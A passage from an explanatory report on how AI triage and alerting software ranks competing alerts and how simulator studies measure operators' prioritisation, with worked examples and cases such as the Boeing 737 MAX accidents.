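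Analysts would struggle to find important alerts that the model had discarded. If they checked 100 discarded alerts a day at random, they would find an important one about once every 2,000 days, or more than five years. Planting known attacks in the stream would test the model much faster, but only on attacks that someone had thought to plant.

If a model learns from analysts' decisions but analysts see only the alerts it ranks highly, they never correct its mistakes about the others. A new type of attack that starts with a low score could keep that score, because nobody examines it and labels it as an attack.

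Harmless activity that triggers alerts, such as an administrator's network scan, is a problem for AI triage too. Connecting the software to maintenance calendars and staff records might help more than a better model, but an attacker using the administrator's account during a planned scan would then look harmless.

A test on stored alerts can measure how many attacks a model keeps, and a simulated analyst can show how quickly a queue should shrink, but neither shows how people would treat the ranking. If a simulated analyst always trusts a high score, it does so because a programmer built it that way. Only a completed experiment with real analysts can establish whether people read past the top of the list, or how often they reject a wrong score.

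### When the AI puts the emergency last

Suppose a brief power dip disrupts a chemical plant and sets off forty alerts. Triage software reduces them to five entries and scores each entry by multiplying the chance that it needs action by the harm each minute of delay would cause.

| Entry | Chance that it needs action | Harm per minute if it does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump stopped | 100% | 8 | 8.0 |
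| Compressor overheating | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Tank level rising | 90% | 4 | 3.6 |
| Column pressure rising | 80% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Low cooling flow at the reactor | 3% | 40 | 1.2 |

Power dips often interrupt the cooling flow briefly, so the model estimates only a 3 per cent chance that the last entry needs action. This time a cooling pipe has burst, which will damage the reactor in eight minutes. If each of the first four entries takes three minutes, an operator who works through the list in order reaches the last entry at minute 12, four minutes too late.

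The software rates the severity correctly, and its ranking follows from its figures, but the 3 per cent figure is wrong. That figure would have had to be 20 per cent for the entry to rank level with the feed pump.

A ranking that also accounted for handling time would have done better, even with the wrong probability. Suppose the operator needs half a minute to compare the flow with another gauge, and four more minutes to isolate the pipe if it has burst. Using the software's probability of a burst, the flow alert takes 0.62 minutes on average. Dividing each alert's score by its handling time gives 2.7 for the feed pump, 1.9 for the flow alert and 1.5 for the compressor, so the flow alert moves from last place to second. The operator deals with the pump by minute 3, discovers the burst at 3.5 and isolates the pipe at 7.5, with half a minute to spare.

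The software could also correct itself as new readings come in. Suppose the flow returns within two minutes in 95 per cent of harmless interruptions and never after a burst. If the flow has not returned by then, the chance of a burst rises from 3 to about 38 per cent, which gives the entry a score of about 15 and puts it first. The formaldehyde system made this kind of correction in the second scenario. It first identified a faulty control valve, but when it checked again ten seconds later, the readings still did not fit, and it changed its diagnosis to a failed nitrogen supply.

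Poor data can make matters worse, depending on how the designer handles them. Lowering an alert's score when its measurements are unreliable reduces false alerts, but it can also hide a real emergency. Halving the cooling entry's score because its flow sensor is old, for example, would push it further from the top. A separate label for data quality would show the operator that the alert is both serious and uncertain, which is a reason to check it soon.

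Both remedies work only if the cooling alert has its own entry. If the software had linked it to the power dip at the second step, the operator would have seen four entries and no sign of a problem at the reactor. The same would happen if the screen showed only the top four entries.

The formaldehyde experiments can't show how often operators would catch such a mistake, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as ideal and recorded any departure from them as a human error. A participant who correctly overruled a bad suggestion would have scored worse for it.

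One observation suggests that people don't simply work on whatever they are told comes first. During the flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but Amazu and colleagues report that all of them went on to deal with other alarms as well. That habit could lead an operator to notice an emergency ranked at the bottom of a list. In this scenario, however, the supervisor was right, and the other alarms drew people away from the one that mattered.

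Anthropic's test, in which few people refused a planted dangerous command, comes closer to measuring whether people catch a mistake. Those people had the command in front of them and only needed to read it. An operator with a bad ranking has a harder task, because every alert at the top of the list may be a real problem, and nothing about those alerts shows that a worse one is ranked below them.

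## How do simulator and human-in-the-loop studies measure prioritisation?

In a human-in-the-loop evaluation, people operate a system, usually in a simulator, while researchers record what they do. The researchers know what has failed and can give every participant the same burst of alerts, which is impossible in a real emergency. But most of these studies record how quickly people notice alerts or how hard the work feels, and few record the order in which people deal with the alerts.

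### Building a study around one fault

Suppose researchers want to know how well a ship's engineer, alone on duty in a narrow channel, ranks the alerts that follow when one of two generators fails. They must first work out which alerts the fault causes. Suppose there are five, and each takes two minutes to handle.

| Alert | Harm per minute of delay |
|---|---|
| A. Steering pump stopped | 40 |
| B. Engine cooling pump stopped | 10 |
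| C. Generator stopped | 5 |
| D. Food store refrigeration stopped | 2 |
| E. Laundry fan stopped | 1 |

The generator alert is the root-cause alert, but the second generator can power everything and the engineer has to restart each machine by hand. Restoring the first generator therefore doesn't clear the other four alerts.

For a small system, researchers can trigger the fault in the simulator and log what happens, but in larger systems the consequences depend on chance. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) derives alerts for a team of disaster-relief robots by simulating the rest of the mission many times from the latest reports. The software calculates the share of runs in which something unwanted happens, such as two robots failing to meet, and raises an alert if that share passes a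 set limit. In one example, losing one robot cut another's chance of making a planned meeting by up to 41 per cent, depending on where and when the first failed.

Random simulation takes many runs to estimate how often a rare consequence occurs. In one study, a robot got caught in a loop of failed rescue attempts in only about three of 20,000 random runs. The study obtained nearly the same probability from 500 runs by forcing the events that lead to the loop and then correcting for how rarely those events occur. It tested the method on simulated missions, without human participants.

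Next, several experienced engineers should rank the alerts separately, then discuss their differences to agree on the right order. They should do this before anyone takes part in the study, so that the results can't influence the answer key. Here the cost-of-delay rule gives A, B, C, D, E. If the engineers still disagree about C and D, the researchers can leave that pair out of the score.

The timing of alerts determines whether participants have to prioritise. If alerts arrive three minutes apart and each takes two minutes to handle, participants can finish one before the next arrives, but if five arrive within a few seconds, they have to choose which to handle first. The order on the screen must also differ from the correct order, or a participant who works down the list will get a perfect score.

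Participants should see the same events too. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used a robot's pre-recorded actions, so everyone watched an identical run until they intervened. Runs diverge once participants intervene. For example, an engineer who restarts a cooling pump early may prevent a temperature alarm that a slower colleague has to handle. The first choice in each burst of alerts is therefore the fairest one to compare.

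Participants need to know the job well enough to judge what matters. If researchers teach a newcomer that steering comes first, they are partly testing whether the newcomer remembers the lesson. Participants also need practice with the controls. Researchers should vary the order of the scenarios between participants so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same scenario. The formaldehyde plant experiments didn't vary the order.

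### What each measure can miss

The time to the first correct action is easy to record, but it combines several stages, such as noticing an alert and ranking it against others. Suppose two engineers both restart the steering pump after 60 seconds. One noticed its alert at once but chose to look at the cooling pump first. The other noticed it after 50 seconds and acted immediately. The delay came from poor ranking in the first case and late detection in the second.

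A time that seems to measure only how quickly operators notice a problem can also include the time taken to handle it. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) measured how long simulated robots spent off their planned paths. They point out that a long time could mean that a participant was slow to notice the robot, or that they sent it to a distant point on its path, which took longer to reach.

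A count of missed alerts can also misrepresent how well an engineer prioritised. An engineer who leaves the laundry fan alert until the scenario ends has made a good decision, but the log may record a miss. One who silences all five alerts without reading them may appear to have missed none. The count also ignores order, so an engineer who handles every alert but leaves the steering until last still gets a perfect score.

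To record the order of response, researchers have to decide what counts as a response. Many operators acknowledge every alert to stop the noise before they start work. The order of their acknowledgements is then just the order of the list, even if they take the first corrective action on each alert in perfect order of priority. Researchers also need a rule for operators who start on one alert, leave it for another and come back.

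Eye tracking can help researchers tell whether an operator deliberately put off an alert or didn't notice it. For example, it shows whether someone looked at a steering alert before working on a cooling pump. However, people can look straight at an alert without taking it in, or hear one without looking. A long look may mean either that the operator considers the alert important or that they don't understand it.

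Workload questionnaires measure how demanding the work felt. The NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In its weighted version, people also compare these six in pairs by how much they contributed to workload. People usually answer after a scenario, so one rating covers both the quiet minutes and the burst of alerts. Two people can report the same workload after handling the alerts in opposite orders. In Sheridan and Tulga's block game, workload ratings fell once people could no longer keep up.

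### Freezing the simulation or asking during it

Researchers can also test situation awareness by asking operators questions. In the freeze method (SAGAT), they stop the simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask about the current situation. They compare the answers with the simulator's records. In SPAM, the method used in the formaldehyde experiments, they ask questions while the simulation runs and the displays are visible, and can also time the answers.

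Freezing the simulation gives an objective score but interrupts the time pressure that makes a burst of alerts difficult. Participants who have been rushing get time to reconsider, and a question about the steering may lead them to think it matters. The method also relies on memory, so it may be a poor measure for operators who know where to find a reading and don't try to remember it.

Asking participants questions during the simulation lets them look things up, as they would at work. But each question also demands attention, much like another alert. A busy participant who understands the situation well may still answer late, or may neglect an alert to answer the question.

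Some professionals object to both methods. Bahodi and colleagues describe a study by Friedrich and colleagues in which air traffic controllers considered probing unsuitable for measuring their awareness. They said they had an overall picture of the traffic, whereas the questions were about particular events.

Self-ratings such as SART avoid interruptions, but they measure something different from freeze questions. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which freeze questions captured what people knew, while SART was more closely related to how confident they felt. An engineer who is sure that the generator should come first could rate their awareness highly and still be wrong.

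Researchers can test ranking directly by asking participants which alert they would deal with next, and why. But the answers show what participants would choose with a moment to think, which may not be what they do when alerts keep arriving.

### Turning an order into a score

Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings, gives an order a score between −1 and 1. It compares every possible pair of alerts. Five alerts make ten pairs, and the formula is:

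Tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ total pairs

Suppose the experts' order is A, B, C, D, E and an engineer's is B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs, eight are in the same order and two are reversed (A with B, and D with E), so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6. Tau is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random orders.

The score counts every pair equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious an error is. An engineer who reverses only A and B gets nine pairs right and one wrong, and scores 0.8. Reversing only D and E gives the same score, but it just means starting a laundry fan before a refrigerator, while reversing A and B leaves a ship in a narrow channel without steering for two extra minutes, which may be fatal.

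Weights can correct this. One method gives each pair a weight equal to the difference in harm per minute between its two alerts. Pair A and B then has a weight of 30, pair D and E has a weight of 1, and all ten weights add up to 172. Reversing A and B gives (142 − 30) ÷ 172, or 0.65. Reversing D and E gives (171 − 1) ÷ 172, or 0.99. The weights also correspond to the harm done. Each alert takes two minutes, so reversing A and B adds 60 units of harm, and reversing D and E adds 2.

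Weighted scores are only as accurate as the experts' estimates of harm. They also don't account for deadlines, so if the ship will run aground after three minutes, researchers should report separately how many participants restored the steering in time.

Another problem is that unanswered alerts can inflate the order score. An engineer who answers only A and B, in the right order, scores a perfect 1 if the researchers count only answered alerts. If they instead count C, D and E as tied for last place, seven pairs are in the right order and three are tied, so the score is 0.7. That is still higher than the 0.6 for the engineer who answered all five, so researchers should report the number of missed alerts with the order score.

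A person can also get a good score by luck. Of the 120 possible orders of five alerts, 14 score at least 0.6, so someone choosing at random would reach that score about 12 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need to test each person on several bursts of alerts before concluding that they are good at ranking.

### Sixteen alerts in a watch

*The Impact of Bridge Alerts on Navigating Officers* (2019) used an experiment with experienced officers on a ship's bridge simulator, along with a questionnaire and interviews, to measure the work that conventional alerts create. The researchers counted the alerts, and recorded and timed each action that an officer took in response. Responding to an alert could involve collecting and interpreting information, making a decision and acting on it.

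On average, an officer received 16 alerts in one watch and spent 22.4 minutes on the 64 actions those alerts triggered. That is four actions and 84 seconds per alert, or 21 seconds per action. On a four-hour watch, a common length at sea, alerts would take up about 9 per cent of the officer's time.

Recording individual actions is more informative than counting alarms because it shows that silencing the sound may be only a small part of the work. It also provides the handling times researchers need to calculate the best order for handling alerts. But the averages don't show whether the 16 alerts came one at a time or in a burst that the officer would have had to rank.

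Officers considered 45 per cent of the alerts over-prioritised and distracting when they arrived, or about seven of the 16 in a watch if these were spread evenly. This measures whether officers agreed with the system's ranking, not how they ranked the alerts themselves. It also can't show whether the system gave an alert too high a priority for the circumstances or the officer underestimated it. Researchers could find out by asking independent experts to judge the same alerts in the same situations.

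Pilots who board ships to guide them through local waters have a similarly low opinion of bridge alerts. In a survey by their international association, IMPA (2026), over 60 per cent of respondents rated the alerts as ineffective or worse on each of eight points about how well they support the bridge team and the pilot. Sixty-seven per cent named navigation equipment, radar and the system that tracks nearby ships as the main sources of alerts. The survey adds evidence that many alerts are unhelpful, but it reports opinions and doesn't test what pilots or officers do when two alerts compete.

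The bridge study measured workload and opinions about priority, but its reported results don't show how officers ranked alerts. The same method could measure ranking if researchers triggered several alerts together, agreed beforehand on the right order for handling them, and compared it with the order of the officers' recorded actions.

### Three hazards at once

Wang and colleagues came closer to simulating a burst of alerts. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled danger, and up to three other vehicles or drones approached from different directions, starting fractions of a second apart. They approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, so they would reach a hovering drone in just over three seconds.

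Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or both. The simulation triggered the vibrations directly, without a learned model. Each person completed 18 trials, three for each of six combinations of display and vehicle. After each trial, they reported the number, locations and order of the hazards, then completed SART and the NASA-TLX.

The published results cover only the two questionnaires, not how often people got the number, position or sequence right. For the drone, average self-rated awareness was 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were also used. For the car, it was 21.3 with the screens alone and 23.7 with the vest alone. For the screens and vest together, the text repeats 23.7, but the table lists 25.5, which fits the scores for the separate parts of the questionnaire.

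Workload was higher for the drone than for the car, and the vest didn't change it significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness. I think this overstates the evidence, because people who felt more aware with the vest may not have located the hazards more accurately. Their reports after each trial could help settle this.

Wang and colleagues also found that workload correlated positively with SART's rating of how demanding a situation is, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.90. They interpret this as evidence that awareness and workload draw on the same mental resources. But they cite a study of control room operators in which SART's questions about demand and the NASA-TLX's questions about mental demand, time pressure and effort measured largely the same thing. Some of the correlation may therefore come from asking similar questions twice.

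The participants reported the order in which hazards had approached, and they had no controls to respond with. The accuracy of these reports, even if it were known, would not measure prioritisation, because the hazard that appears first may not be the one to avoid first. Another version of the experiment could give participants only a few seconds to say which hazard they would avoid first.

### Alerts for supervisors of robot teams

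People who supervise several robots have to decide which robot needs help most, so experiments on them might show how operators rank competing demands. In *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024), participants assigned tasks to robots in search and rescue missions where communications were unreliable. The alert software used rules of thumb and simulations of how the mission might unfold to estimate risks and suggest new tasks for the robots.

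With the alerts, supervisors made better and faster decisions and achieved better mission results. People who trusted automation more performed better when they had alerts. The abstract doesn't report a measure of the order in which people responded. The better mission results could come from better ranking, noticing a risk sooner or accepting a good suggestion. Giving one group the risk alerts and another the alerts plus suggestions could separate some of these effects.

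Bahodi and colleagues tested simpler warnings on 21 people, mostly students, who supervised three or six simulated robots. Every five seconds, a robot began to stray from its path. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. In some conditions, an orange icon marked a robot that had strayed, while in others participants had to spot it on the map.

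With six robots, the icons shortened the average response by about 2.1 seconds, and the median number of robots that stopped fell from two to zero. With three robots, the icons saved about one second. These results concern detection and reaction time. The researchers kept the rate of new problems constant to avoid a queue, which made the times easier to interpret but gave participants less need to rank problems.

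*Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared three groups of people who used a team of robots to search for victims. One group had no alarms, one saw all of them, and one saw only the alarm at the top of the software's ranked list. The groups didn't differ in the area they searched or the number of victims they found, but people who saw every alarm detected robot failures and victims faster. This suggests that hiding the rest of a ranked list can slow detection. It doesn't show how well people ranked the alarms when they could see them all.

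Alerts from a learned model have so far been tested under easier conditions. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software on 134 simulated missions to request help when a person was likely to improve a robot's progress. They report that it reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novices without worsening experts' performance. However, the software learned when one robot should ask, so the operator had no competing robots to rank. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, gave 39 people several robots to monitor and interrupted them with robot faults or unrelated messages, but measured their task performance rather than how they prioritised.

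| Study | What it measured | Did it measure how people ranked alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of Bridge Alerts on Navigating Officers* | Number of alerts and actions, handling time, opinions about priority | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Self-rated awareness and workload | No |
| Al-Hussaini and colleagues | Decision speed, decision quality, mission performance | None reported in the abstract |
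| Bahodi and colleagues | Detection and reaction time, robots stopped, mental effort | No |
| Chien and colleagues | Detection time, area searched, victims found | No, but one group saw only the software's top choice |
| Jiang and colleagues | Exploration progress, number of alerts, workload | No, there was only one robot |

Researchers have measured prioritisation more directly in simpler tasks. Newlin and colleagues recorded which of two alarms students answered first, and Sheridan and Tulga compared the moving blocks people chose with those a program chose. There is still no experiment that scores choices this way during a realistic burst of alerts, with operators who know the system.

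### Does the effect last?

A single session can't show how people will use an aid after weeks of practice. Operators may learn when to trust a ranking, or they may stop checking it or start to ignore it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use.

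Their design randomly assigns people to have the aid throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or lose it at different times. These invented results show average order scores in the eighth week of such a trial of an AI system that ranks alerts.

| AI ranking in weeks 1 to 7 | AI ranking in week 8 | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
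| Yes | No | 0.50 |

People using the ranking for the first time score 0.20 higher than those who have never had it. After seven weeks of use, the gain falls to 0.05. People who lose the ranking score 0.10 lower than those who never had it, which suggests that their own skill has declined. A one-day experiment would find only the initial gain of 0.20.

Many trials instead switch the advice on and off from case to case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result, because people who have already used the advice may decide differently even when it is off. In the invented example, testing people with and without the ranking after they had used it for seven weeks would show a benefit of 0.15, three times the real gain over never having had it. Wang and Baiocchi's method covers software that recommends a single decision, so researchers would have to adapt it to a ranked list, where an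 operator can follow the first item and ignore the rest.

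## Do the tests reproduce the overload and ambiguity of real deployments?

Even a test that scores people's choices accurately can mislead if the simulator leaves out alerts that the real fault would set off. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The alerts in those cockpits were conventional ones based on sensors, not learned models.

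### What Boeing's simulator left out

Boeing had given the 737 MAX a function called MCAS to improve its handling at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. If just one sensor indicated too high an angle while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

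The US accident investigator NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, because it wanted to know how the pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause.

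But the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, and sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The table compares the test with the two accident flights and with the flight before the first accident, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault.

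| Sign of trouble | Boeing's test | Flight before the Lion Air accident | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser pushes the nose down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other alerts that the NTSB mentions | None | A warning light for the control-feel system | None | Master Caution |

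The order of events was different too. In the simulator, the stabiliser movement was the only problem. On all three flights, the stick shaker started around take-off, but MCAS didn't move the stabiliser until the crew had retracted the flaps, and by then the pilots were already dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instruments.

### Three crews, one faulty sensor

On the flight before the first accident, the crew countered several automatic movements before noticing that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain said they had worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabiliser.

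The next crew, on Lion Air 610, asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots used the switches on the control wheel to counter each movement, but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

After that accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the flight manual changed to describe the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and emphasise the cutout switches. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 discussed those switches and apparently used them after the second automatic movement. They still had to keep pulling on the control column because the aircraft remained trimmed nose-down. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft didn't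 recover.

Boeing's safety assessment had relied on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorised for the failure.

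Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classed unwanted MCAS movement as "major", which carries less demanding safety requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

As assumed, all three crews countered the stabiliser's movement by re-trimming, at least at first. But none immediately identified a runaway stabiliser and began the procedure for it, although Boeing had concluded that pilots would do so if the movement continued. A test in which the moving stabiliser is the only sign of trouble can't show whether pilots will choose that procedure from among several.

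Section 25.1322 of the US airworthiness rules already required alerts to be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when there are several at once. The NTSB concludes that neither Boeing's written assessment nor its simulator tests examined how the combination of alerts would affect which procedure pilots put first. It doesn't conclude that Boeing broke the rule.

There is strong evidence that these alerts were missing from the test, but weaker evidence that they caused the crews to prioritise badly. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told a Senate committee in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019) that the pilots had been uncertain how to prioritise the alerts. But the NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Flight recorders show what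 a crew did and said, and investigators have to infer from that what the crew understood.

One of the three crews landed safely with the same combination of alerts, so the alerts didn't make the problem unsolvable. Differences in training and experience may have affected the outcome too. An experiment could isolate the effect of the additional alerts by giving half the crews the stabiliser movement alone and the other half the same movement with all the alerts from a failed sensor, then comparing how soon each group started the right procedure.

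### What has changed since the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and the manufacturers of all other large airliners certified in the United States to consider every alert that might accompany a fault before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. Where necessary, manufacturers should then change the design, procedures or training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

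In its remaining recommendations, the NTSB asks the FAA to develop reliable ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to write these methods into its rules and guidance. It also asks for design standards for software that helps crews identify a failure and the most urgent action when several alerts are active, followed by a requirement to install such software.

According to the NTSB, an FAA team reported in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. The NTSB also cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

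The FAA has since standardised its criteria for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, replaces a 1988 version that the NTSB had criticised for letting manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, without giving clear direction on multiple alerts. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the FAA also aimed to issue new guidance on pilots' reaction times to failures by the end of 2025.

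Work on the alerts themselves has moved more slowly. In 2021, the FAA's human factors advisers pointed out that the alerting rule rested on studies about 40 years old (FAA, 2021). The agency planned to research design standards for new alerting systems from mid-2024 to late 2025, but its advisers reported that it had not confirmed the funding by March 2024 (FAA, 2024). Holder (2024) reported in *Findings and Recommendations* that the project was still waiting for funding that October and might take several years, and she called the current guidance "woefully out of date".

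The rule's wording on multiple alerts has not changed either. CustomsMobile's *Flightcrew alerting* reproduced the same requirement in February 2026 that the NTSB quoted in 2019. The Department of Transportation says a proposed FAA revision of the airworthiness rules for large aircraft addresses NTSB recommendations, but its summary does not specify which ones.

According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*, every 737 MAX must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The deadline is three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version. Silencing a false stick shaker removes one distraction from this particular failure, but pilots must first be sure that the warning is false, and silencing it doesn't help them rank the alerts that remain.

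Manufacturers have also worked on their test methods. After the accidents, a working group of GAMA, an aircraft manufacturers' association, made 15 recommendations on matters such as assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of pilots for tests (GAMA, 2023). The group later published a method for predicting flight crew errors, listed on GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page. These publications are voluntary guidance from the industry that has to pay for the tests.

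### How experiments compare with a real emergency

Boeing's test was part of a safety assessment. Most research on competing alerts comes from experiments, which also often leave out parts of a real emergency. The table compares three experiments in simulated process plants with the 1994 emergency at the Milford Haven refinery. All of them involved conventional alarms, although the formaldehyde experiment also gave some participants AI advice.

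| | Sasol display experiment | Ethylene plant experiment | Formaldehyde plant experiment | Milford Haven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | 110 in ten minutes on average | About 250 in total without improved alarms, rate not reported | Not reported | 275 in the last 11 minutes |
| Duration | Not reported | Not reported | 15 to 18 minutes per scenario | About five hours |
| Faults | Not reported | A stopped compressor and a valve with a false reading | One main fault per scenario | Several disturbed units and a valve with a false reading |
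| Share of false alarms | Not reported | Not reported | Some nuisance alarms, share not reported | Not reported |
| Did people expect trouble? | Yes, they knew it was a test | Yes, and they knew a valve would fail | Yes, they knew it was a test | Not this emergency |
| Competing duties | Not reported | About 120 control actions without automation | Researchers' questions | Keeping disturbed units running |
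| Experience | Working plant operators | Qualified operators | Mostly master's students | Refinery operators |
| One right answer? | Yes, researchers knew the underlying problems | Yes, find the valve | A set response for each fault | Only clear afterwards |

Experiments come closest to real emergencies in how fast alarms arrive. At Milford Haven, two operators received alarms at a rate of 250 in ten minutes, or 125 each if they divided them equally. The Sasol experiment's average of 110 was not far below that. Cruise ships have logged thousands, but nobody can read alarms that fast, so a laboratory has little reason to reproduce that rate.

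The duration of a real overload is harder to reproduce. A participant who copes for 18 minutes may not cope for five hours, because fatigue and unresolved problems accumulate. Operators also have to decide whether to keep operating or shut down, which a short scenario seldom requires. An experiment that scores only responses to individual alarms would miss a mistake such as the failure to shut down the unit at the Milford Haven refinery.

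Researchers also choose faults with an agreed best response, because they need an answer key. That excludes cases in which competent people disagree, which affects how well the results apply elsewhere. On the first Lion Air flight, the crew used three checklists, and each matched something happening in the cockpit. It is much easier to see which one should have come first for someone who already knows that a sensor had failed.

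Few of these studies report the share of false alarms, although it strongly affects how people respond. Field studies of AI alerts are better at reporting it, and in the sepsis studies most alerts were false. An experiment in which most AI alerts are true could therefore make clinicians seem more responsive than they would be on a ward. Participants would be right to trust those alerts, so the fault would lie with the experiment's design.

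Using experienced participants doesn't remove all the differences between tests and real deployments. The qualified operators in the ethylene experiment knew to look for a faulty valve, whereas an operator in a working plant first has to suspect that the reading on the screen could be wrong.

### Does it matter that participants expect trouble?

People often respond differently when an emergency surprises them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator on emergencies they regularly practised, such as stalls. The pilots responded well when the emergency occurred as it did in training, but their responses were slower and varied more from pilot to pilot when it came unexpectedly.

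The emergencies were familiar, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the difference. Pilots in training often know which emergency is coming and need only carry out the response, whereas in flight they must first recognise it. The study covered single emergencies, not competing alerts, but surprise should matter at least as much when a pilot has several possible explanations to choose from.

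The windshear experiment by Dehais and colleagues also suggests that surprise matters, since most of the pilots who missed the alarm had not yet heard it in an easier landing. Most experiments on alerts remove that surprise by letting participants practise with the alarms first.

Stress may widen the gap. NASA research cited by the NTSB found that emergencies demand extra effort, partly because pilots have few chances to practise the skills involved. It also concluded that several competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, so that responses come late or in the wrong order. That conclusion draws partly on accident data, in which stress, workload and surprise usually occur together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

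However, expecting a fault doesn't always improve a response. Participants who know that one is coming may treat harmless readings as suspicious. They may also respond to every alert because they assume that the researchers included it for a reason. A test could then exaggerate both how often people respond to false alerts and how well they detect true ones.

### Emergencies that most operators never meet

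Serious events are rare in real flights. The FAA's guidance on safety assessments gives the chance of any rejected take-off as 1.5 in 10,000 flights, and the chance of one at high speed, when stopping is most dangerous, as 7 in a million. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would reject a take-off about once every 13 years on average, and at high speed about once every 286 years, but could do both in one morning in a simulator.

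People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything seem to stop looking sooner.

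This appears to conflict with the experiment by Stanton and colleagues, in which the share of important messages made no significant difference. But that experiment was small and never made important messages rarer than 1 in 50. The tasks also differed, since Stanton's participants classified short messages as they arrived, while Wolfe's had to search each picture and decide when to stop looking.

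The search result is probably more relevant to long lists than to loud alarms. A security analyst scrolling through alerts that are nearly all harmless has to decide how far to read, and an operator checking the bottom of a list ranked by AI does too. An experiment in which one alert in 20 is an attack would be much easier than the work at the security centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied, where about one alert in 10,000 was an attack.

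Reproducing the true rate of important alerts would take a great deal of time. If an analyst reads 500 alerts in a shift and one in ten thousand matters, an important alert comes up once every 20 shifts on average. To see how ten analysts each respond to five important alerts, researchers would have to observe about 1,000 shifts. Most experiments avoid this by making important alerts common, so they can't measure the effect of rarity.

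### What changes after weeks of use

Operators also gain experience of a tool over time, and single-session tests can be wrong about it in either direction. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of software that advises people into two parts:

Effect after repeated use = immediate effect + habituation effect

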